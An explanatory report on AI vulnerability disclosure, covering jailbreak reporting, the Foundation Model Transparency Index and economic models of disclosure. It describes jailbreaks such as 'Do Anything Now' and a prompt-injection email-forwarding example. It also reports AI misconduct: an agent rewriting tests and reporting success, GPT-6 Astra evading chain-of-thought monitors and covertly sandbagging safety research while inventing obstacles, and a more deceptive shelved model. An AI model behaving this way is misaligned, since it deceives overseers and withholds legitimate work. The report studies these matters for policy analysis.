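# Why AI developers may stop disclosing vulnerabilities as commercial stakes rise

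## What an AI developer can disclose, and to whom

In computer security, disclosure means telling someone outside a company about a weakness in the company's product, or about harm the weakness has caused. Software firms and outside researchers have argued for some thirty years about how to do it, and most people on both sides now accept a common set of practices. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers came to those practices late. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), learn of problems from users, outside researchers, government testers and their own staff. They publish some of what they learn, pass some of it to a government or to another company, and keep the rest.

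One worry is that developers will withhold more of what they know about vulnerabilities as their models earn more money, because they will have more revenue to lose by admitting a problem. But higher revenue could also encourage disclosure, since a richer company has more to lose if someone else exposes the problem first. Counting all disclosures together wouldn't test either hypothesis, because a company may disclose one kind of problem but not another, or tell a regulator what it keeps from its customers.

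### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any property of an AI system that can lead to harm or unintended behaviour | A medical chatbot gets doses wrong more often for children than for adults |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone can exploit to make a system do what its makers meant to prevent | Hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant forward its user's email to a stranger |
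| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model past its safeguards | A model refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions but answers the same request inside a role-play |
| Misalignment signal | Evidence that a model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend | A coding agent, told to repair a program, rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, and reports success |
| Incident | An event in which a flaw caused harm or unauthorised effects | An agent deletes a customer's database |
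| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The agent issues the same deletion command, which fails because its password has expired |

A jailbreak is universal if it works across many harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an early case. Users of the first ChatGPT could add a passage known as "Do Anything Now" to almost any forbidden question and get an answer.

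"Flaw" is the widest of the six terms, and researchers define it differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts anything that lets a system violate a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) counts unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's intent and scope as the developer has stated them. The second definition is easier to apply, but it gives the developer some control over what counts as a flaw. Under that paper's proposal, a company that releases a bare model for others to build on could write a statement of purpose that rules out many reports in advance.

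The main distinction between events is whether they caused harm or only could have. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls events that caused harm "AI incidents" and those that could have "AI hazards". A near miss is a hazard, even though something did happen and someone inside the company may have seen it.

### One report, from discovery to disclosure

Suppose a biologist finds that laying out a question in a certain way gets a commercial model to discuss pathogens in detail it normally refuses to give. She tries the layout on thirty refused questions, and it works on twenty-two. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software vulnerabilities, divides the life of such a finding into seven phases: discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation,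 remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. The biologist's report can be dropped at almost any of these phases.

She may never send it, because she has probably broken the developer's usage policy by asking her thirty questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith, may not cover her either. Both men test models for weaknesses and are arguing for reform, so they are not neutral, but broader figures are consistent with their account. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases, against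 90% for model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. The sample extends far beyond frontier developers, and model providers were typically the clearest about what they would accept. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could name only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

Even if someone reporting a flaw finds an address, the report may go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A developer that wants to act on a report can also lack the information it needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model is used in many products.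 Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

Once an engineer has reproduced the jailbreak, someone has to record what it does, when the company learned of it, and who knows about it. Every later step depends on that internal record, as would any inquiry by a court or regulator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest fear of lawsuits as a possible motive for silence, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that it could deter developers from documenting risks. They do not show a company acting on that motive.

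Then comes the severity rating, where a report can vanish without anyone ignoring it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It has four axes:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
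- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which staff may raise but not lower. If the first axis scores zero, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, before any other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same output today scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The biologist's case would depend on a similar judgement about whether the answers go beyond what a textbook offers, and competent people could disagree about that.

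Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one finding, with large consequences. In June 2026 the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Three days after the model's release, the government imposed an export control that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and every other model the company tested could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the findings, took a similar view in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. The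 administration stressed that its source was a highly credible partner, and CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, treated the severity as unresolved. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, the company's assessment of the severity might have been the only one.

Anthropic's fix was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding. A developer that expects paying customers to complain has a reason to delay or narrow such a fix. Once a company fixes a model that runs on its own servers, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem, as Cattell and colleagues observe. Unless the biologist saved her results, only the developer then has proof that the problem existed.

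Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. Some programmes that pay for reports have contracts that forbid it. Longpre and colleagues looked at twelve reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

### Four audiences

The CERT Coordination Center reduces disclosure to two questions that everyone who knows of a vulnerability should keep asking: what to do about it, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" For a model flaw, four main groups need to know, and they need different information.

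Affected parties are the people who use the model, the businesses that build on it and anyone it has harmed. A hospital with a chatbot built on the biologist's model could switch the chatbot off, add a filter or search its logs for signs of misuse. To do that, it needs to know which versions are exposed and what to look for, but it usually doesn't need full instructions for exploiting the flaw. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that disclosures about machine learning mostly inform vendors and recommended that they do more to inform users.

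Other developers need the recipe for an attack so they can test it on their own models and train their own classifiers with it. Anthropic said in an early, undated pledge, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that it was piloting a process for telling other laboratories about significant risks. The pledge records only an intention, and the survey of twelve systems suggests there is little public evidence of such sharing.

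A government can respond to a jailbreak in ways no company can. CNAS wants US agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and choose a response that fits the danger, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. If a jailbreak helps attackers break into a certain kind of system, the government can also help the owners secure those systems before the model is fixed.

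Public disclosure can help customers compare products, researchers look for patterns, and legislators decide whether voluntary reporting is enough, even though none of them can patch the vulnerabilities. Aggregate figures would serve most of these purposes, such as the number of serious jailbreaks reported to a developer and how long it took to fix them.

A developer has a legitimate reason to keep a vulnerability secret from the public, because the public includes attackers. The CERT Coordination Center warns that announcing a problem before there is a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one arrives. The danger is acute with jailbreaks, since many are text that anyone can paste. Anthropic's scale gives a technique that is already public the highest score for ease of discovery, so early publication can itself make a jailbreak more severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far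 more disclosure, agree that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly before a fix. But this argument justifies withholding only the working details, and only until the flaw is fixed. It doesn't justify permanently hiding that the flaw existed, and it is a much weaker reason to withhold a confidential warning from a government or a rival developer.

### How software reached its compromise

Software vendors once made the same argument with no time limit. *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces a short history by Kendra Albert, who spoke on the subject at a security conference in 2025. In the 1990s, advocates of full disclosure argued that companies were leaving bugs unfixed and would continue until someone embarrassed them in public. The companies replied that publication led to attacks on systems nobody had yet repaired, especially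 when the repair was hard.

After years of dispute, the two sides settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the problem privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix it (the embargo), and then the finding becomes public. CERT/CC has acted as an intermediary since 1988, before the dispute peaked. It can take up a report that a vendor has ignored, or bring together several vendors whose products share a weakness, and then publish an advisory.

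The bargain held because the finder could always disclose the vulnerability publicly instead. Schneier wrote in 2007 that private reporting had become possible only because full disclosure was the norm, and that it would remain a good idea only while full disclosure was the threat.

### Why model flaws fit the compromise badly

A conventional bug is usually either present or absent, but a model behaves differently from one attempt to the next, and everyone expects it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter. A vendor learns almost nothing from one missed message, but an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. In the many cases between these two, a vendor can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that the reporter cannot check. The biologist counted twenty-two successes in thirty attempts, but the developer may run its own sample,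 get 3%, and call the system within tolerance. This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports on a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears.

A flaw may also transfer from one model to another, and the affected products can be harder to trace than in ordinary software, where an investigator can often find which products contain a faulty shared component. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes flaws that could go unnoticed in dozens of products built on the same technology when the reporter tells only one vendor. In an extreme case, CERT/CC issued a notice that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, but had no obvious party to notify because nobody owns the method or has a list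 of the products that rely on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the British cyber and AI security agencies endorsed public reporting programmes but left open how to handle transferable attacks.

A flaw in a model also can't always be patched as cleanly as a faulty line of code. The developer may have to retrain the model or put another classifier in front of it, and neither is certain to remove the underlying weakness. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed therefore has no clear end date, and a developer could truthfully say for years that it was still working on the problem. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave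 dispute Google's argument that such repairs take long-term effort across disciplines, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also update it for every customer at once, unlike makers of household devices. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks of the government's order.

The compromise works least well for misalignment signals, because usually only the developer sees them. They tend to appear in training runs, internal tests and the logs of staff who use a model before release. Outside evaluators with early access catch some, and others appear once customers have the product, but the rest leave nothing for an outsider to examine. Software companies also find bugs in their own products and sometimes fix them quietly, but they know that other people have the program and that, as the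 CERT Coordination Center cautions, whatever one person can find another can find too. Outsiders don't have a developer's training logs. When engineers catch an unreleased model deceiving its testers, no outside finder is in a position to publish the discovery, so the threat that Schneier thought the whole arrangement depended on is missing. The case for secrecy is usually weaker too, since news of the deception gives an attacker little to use.

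## Has disclosure by AI developers fallen?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many flaws AI developers find, so researchers have measured disclosure indirectly, by scoring what companies publish. The longest-running attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other American universities have issued three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a large AI model used as the base for many products.) The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. This is weak evidence that developers disclose less as their models earn more, because most of the fall has another explanation and only a small part of the index deals with flaws.

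### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model's capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, from usage policies to monitoring. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The team compiled reports for the other six from public documents, which it searched for with an AI agent's help. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into taking part.

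Scores fell sharply for three of the largest developers: Meta from 60 to 31, the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. But IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score any company has achieved, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

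Fewer companies also cooperated. Fourteen of the 19 developers the team contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports this as a fall from 74% to 30%. The longer contact list explains only part of the fall, because the number of reports halved and all seven came from companies that had taken part before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third said this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

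### How much of the fall is real

Much of the fall in the average score comes from a change in the companies scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI (now SpaceXAI) entered the index in 2025 with an average score below 22, while several companies from the 2024 edition dropped out. The scores of the nine companies in both editions imply an average fall of only five or six points, about a third of the overall fall.

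That smaller figure includes a combined gain of 47 points by IBM and Writer, while the other seven companies lost about 14 points each on average. Every frontier developer that the team scored in both years declined: Anthropic by 5 points, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29. The average decline among these four, whose flaws matter most here, was larger than the average across all nine companies.

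Some of the decline in scores comes from stricter indicators. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions; 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 from older ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in broad terms, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points.

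Scores also depend on who wrote the report. Reports that the team compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves, partly because companies reveal things in their own reports that nobody else could find. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which must account for some of its 37-point fall. But Meta wrote its own report in both years, and its score still fell by almost half.

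Like-for-like comparisons show more clearly that OpenAI and Meta stopped disclosing some information they had once given. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named nobody. OpenAI's document for its earlier GPT-4 model described how reviewers and automated systems caught users who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. The equivalent document for o3, the model scored in 2025, contained very little about this enforcement. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse, but published no such list for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 at all.

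### Secrets and flaws

Most of the index covers information that a competitor might copy or a copyright holder might sue over. A developer could refuse to describe its training data and still report every jailbreak it discovers. The sections on risks and on monitoring after release come closest to covering flaws, and some companies did much better there than on disclosing what went into building their models.

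| Company | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Computing power, 2025 | Risks, 2025 | Monitoring after release, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 100% | 40% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 0% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 11% | 20% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 0% | 60% | 71% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 22% | 20% | 29% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 43% |
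| xAI | not scored | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all companies scored | 58 | 41 | 26% | 32% | 43% |

OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for disclosing their computing power, but each earned 60% of the points on risks, so their silence looks selective. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators because the information was proprietary and secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google cited trade secrets and the danger that someone could reverse-engineer its models. Commercial value clearly gives developers a reason to hide how they build a model, but this doesn't establish whether it also makes them hide what is wrong with the model.

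The results on risk are still poor. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, which is that good capability results help sell a model, while evidence of risk may help someone sue the developer. This explanation fits the hypothesis, but the results cover a single year. The section on monitoring was new in 2025, and the section on risks merged three older ones, so neither can be compared cleanly with earlier results.

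Even a high score on monitoring is weak evidence of how many flaws a company has disclosed. Three of the seven indicators measure whether the developer pays outsiders for reports, explains how to submit them and has a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. A company could earn all three points before disclosing a single flaw. Two more measure whether it discloses security incidents and misuse, but the scorers can't know which incidents it left out. The index also misses some real disclosures. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has disclosed much more than Anthropic about its products' effects on users' mental health, a subject that no indicator covers.

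Commercial pressure can also push companies towards disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it has reason to ask for evidence before it buys. IBM advertises its models on this basis. But Amazon, also in this group, scored only 39. IBM and Writer may have less to protect. They say their flagship models cost about $10 million and $7–8 million to build, while the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

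### Later grades and tighter publication rules

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, the experts gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or lower. Only one of the ten indicators behind these grades is about reporting serious incidents. Others include whether a company had signed certain international commitments and whether it had answered the institute's questionnaire, which five of the nine had done.

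The evidence collected for the incident indicator is more useful than the grade. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google's policy was to "aim" to inform the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. The institute found no commitment to notify governments from xAI or Mistral. A company can still disclose without a written duty, and the institute listed nine reports OpenAI had published since February 2024 on people misusing its models. Such reports are less damaging to the company than most, though, because they describe what hostile users did and show the company catching them.

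The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades don't show a trend in disclosure either when compared with those from the previous winter. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C overall and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+, but these grades cover safety practice as a whole. The panel was most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Voluntary promises to report flaws are probably no firmer, although a company that weakens a promise to pause hasn't concealed a flaw by doing so.

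Research papers can also make flaws public, and at least one laboratory has made them harder to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review. Current and former researchers described a six-month hold on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a reluctance to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look bad beside their rivals. The company reportedly stopped one paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

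This matches the hypothesis more closely than anything in the transparency index, because the researchers tied the restrictions to competition and to unflattering results about the company's own product. However, it relies on unnamed sources at one company, and nobody has published a count of the papers that the review stopped or delayed. A smaller but better documented episode that spring was Google's late release of the model card for Gemini 2.5, the document that describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Customers were using the model before they could read its safety results. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

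### Damaging findings that developers published themselves

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published several findings that made its most advanced models look worse, which suggests that rising commercial value doesn't simply silence developers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Staff using it internally saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Outsiders were unlikely to see these internal failures, whereas the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had a victim outside the company. However, OpenAI published the account after it had made changes, when it could present the problem and the response together.

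OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and it also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers could read about the evasion risk at launch, alongside OpenAI's claim that Astra was the "most intelligent and aligned" model in the world. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that OpenAI wrote in the longer technical document that it would probably fail to notice if the model covertly held back its abilities.

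Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "very worried" this was already happening on safety work that the model disliked. On 4 November OpenAI confirmed much of his suspicion in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the tasks as safety research and about 16% when it described them as research into making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

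The drop came with signs that Astra had ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI argued that Astra should have openly refused many of these. Astra instead did worse work and said nothing, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

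This is the kind of finding a developer could most easily have kept to itself. It is a misalignment signal in a flagship product, found through internal research, and OpenAI disclosed it along with an admission that its safeguards had failed. The disclosure is strong evidence against the idea that developers stop disclosing once enough money is involved. But OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose, because an employee had publicly raised the same concern about two months earlier and staying silent would have carried its own risk. Customers were already using Astra during those two months without access to the measured result. The published facts do not establish when OpenAI first had the numbers.

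The model's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a more mixed case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The more specific reasons came out through the press. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had learned that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

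OpenAI gave up revenue, at least for a time, by not selling the model, so it did not put sales ahead of its test results. Customers had less need for the details because they were never exposed to the flaw. Other developers did need them, since a training method that makes one company's model more deceptive may do the same to another's. They can't learn what to test for from a general statement that a model "fell short".

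Most of these examples come from OpenAI, one of the companies whose transparency score fell in 2025. A developer can become more secretive about how it builds models while publishing more about how they misbehave. Alibaba has published such material too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it with disclosing its models' tendencies towards misalignment more openly than its peers, and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

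### Why a count of disclosures is not enough

The number of flaws a developer publishes depends on how many its models have, what share of them it finds, and what share of its findings it discloses. The hypothesis is only about the last of these. Suppose a company finds 20 serious flaws in 2024 and publishes 10. In 2026, with more capable models and better tests, it finds 60 and publishes 15. The count has risen by half, but the share disclosed has fallen from 50% to 25%. Conversely, a company whose models became safer would publish fewer findings even if it hid nothing.

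The number of reports also depends on how a company groups its cases into reports. The institute's list of OpenAI's misuse reports has five entries for 2024 and three for 2025, but some of the 2024 reports dealt with a single influence operation, while the later ones each covered many cases.

Incident counts don't help much more. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). More people used AI in 2025 and more journalists wrote about it, so the 55% rise could reflect more harm, more attention or both. It doesn't show that developers became more open, since a newspaper can report an incident that the company never mentioned. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, judged that between 2025 and 2026 leading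 companies made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, while the rest of the field made limited progress. In the same analysis, it concluded that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

A developer's internal records could supply the missing total, the number of vulnerabilities it knew about. For each one, an auditor would need to know when the company learned of it, how severe the company judged it to be, and when and to whom the company disclosed it. The auditor could then publish the share disclosed at each level of severity and the typical delay, without revealing how the vulnerabilities work. Separate figures for governments, customers, other developers and the public would show whether a company had become more secretive or had only changed whom it told. The auditor would also have to look for vulnerabilities that staff had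 rated too low or never recorded, since an audit gives a company a new reason to do both.

Outside testers can check how complete such records are. Suppose government testers find 40 jailbreaks in a model, the developer's records list 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The developer has found half of the testers' jailbreaks, so if the two groups searched independently, it has probably found about half of all jailbreaks, which puts the total near 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same easy jailbreaks. The method fails for misalignment signals that appear only in training runs or internal use, because outsiders have no list to compare.

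Court cases, leaks and employees who speak out provide another sample of flaws. For each flaw, an investigator can try to find out whether the company already knew about it and whom it had told. This sample probably overstates how often companies conceal flaws, because flaws that a company discloses promptly rarely come to light in these ways.

Even a reliable disclosure rate wouldn't show that money caused any change. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and over the past three years their revenue, model capabilities, legal duties and press attention have all grown together. Comparing models within one company would be more informative. If a developer disclosed flaws in the model that brings in most of its revenue less often, or later, than equally severe flaws in its free or experimental models, commercial value would be a much more likely explanation.

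## How a company weighs disclosing a flaw against withholding it

The available counts are not enough to show whether money makes developers disclose less, so this section considers what a company gains and loses by withholding a flaw. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods. They first concluded that a seller gains nothing by withholding information, because buyers will assume the worst. Later work found several conditions under which withholding it benefits the seller, and AI developers meet most of them.

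### Why silence should give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may leave the label blank or write something vague. If the label is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples inside could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers will pay only the lowest price consistent with a vague label, so the seller may as well print the true number.

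Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates it with students who can choose whether to report their grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 report theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by reporting. Once they report, the silent average drops to 2.45, and students just above that have a reason to report too. The process continues until nobody gains by staying silent.

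Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a customer. The customer treats anything the salesman leaves out with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. If AI customers behaved this way, a developer that published no tests for deception would look as bad as one whose model had failed them. Most companies in the 2025 transparency index published no risk tests at launch, yet they kept selling.

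To reach their result, Grossman and Milgrom explicitly assumed that disclosure costs nothing, that the buyer can check what the seller discloses, and that the buyer knows the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that this means the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which no customer of an AI developer can do. He also worked out a version in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads only the summary of a long safety document is in a similar position.

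Unravelling also requires buyers to take a company's silence as a sign that its product is unsafe. According to the abstract of *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a firm's incentive to disclose weakens if even a small fraction of consumers naively buy as if every product were very safe.

Grossman thought a warranty could serve the same purpose as disclosure when buyers can't verify quality. A car's workmanship is hard to judge, but anyone can see when the car has broken down, and buyers would distrust a seller who offered less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay when its agent deletes a customer's database. However, software usually comes with a licence agreement that limits the vendor's liability, as Telang and Wattal (2005) observed in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*.

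### When silence pays

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. In Smith's simplified version, a firm knows its own value x, and disclosing it costs a fixed amount c. The firm discloses only if x is above a threshold T, which satisfies

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

The left side is what a firm at the threshold keeps after paying to disclose. The right side is the average value of the firms that stay silent, which is what investors will pay for a silent firm. Suppose that reporting a grade reduces its value to a student by 0.2 grade points. Students above 2.4 then report their grades, and the rest, who average 2.2, stay silent. A student with a 2.4 would also be left with 2.2 after reporting.

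Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises work by Verrecchia showing that the disclosure threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise. A company can therefore withhold an ambiguous test result more easily than a clear one. For an AI developer, the costs of disclosure include helping attackers, giving rivals clues about how it trains its models, and creating statements that a future claimant's lawyer could quote. Some of these costs shrink with time. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, notes that a falling cost lowers the threshold, which could explain why firms delay some news instead of withholding it permanently. OpenAI published its July 2026 account of its long-horizon model only after changing its safeguards, which is consistent with this explanation.

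A fixed cost of disclosure is a reason to expect more openness as stakes rise. At a cost of 0.2 points, 20% of the students stay silent. If grades were spread over a range twice as wide, so that each student had more to gain or lose, the same cost would silence only 10%. Smith reports a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that the cost of disclosure should depend on how much the firm is worth. The effect of commercial value on disclosure depends largely on whether the cost rises with the firm's worth. The cost of staff time stays roughly the same as a company grows, but lost sales grow with it.

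Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would not help a competitor. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any news. Suppose half the students have not yet received their grades and cannot prove it. An employer who meets a silent student can't tell whether she is hiding a bad grade or still waiting for one. Students who know their grade is below about 2.83 can now hide among those who are waiting, and the average grade of the whole silent group is also 2.83. If only one student in ten is still waiting, the threshold falls to about 2.48. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, likewise found that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know it has information.

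Dye's explanation fits signs of misalignment well. If a developer doesn't mention deception in its new model, it may have looked and found none, never looked, or found some and kept quiet. Smith advises using Verrecchia's explanation where managers clearly have the information and Dye's where investors can't be sure they do. By that rule, Verrecchia's is better when a developer ignores a jailbreak that an outsider emailed to it, because the outsider knows the company was told. Dye's is better for problems the developer found during a training run.

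A company can also avoid learning about a flaw by not testing for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms deciding whether to pay for a test of how much harm their product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets a bad result can keep quiet, and buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested. If the law requires disclosure, a firm must publish whatever it learns, so the test is worth less to it and fewer firms pay for one.

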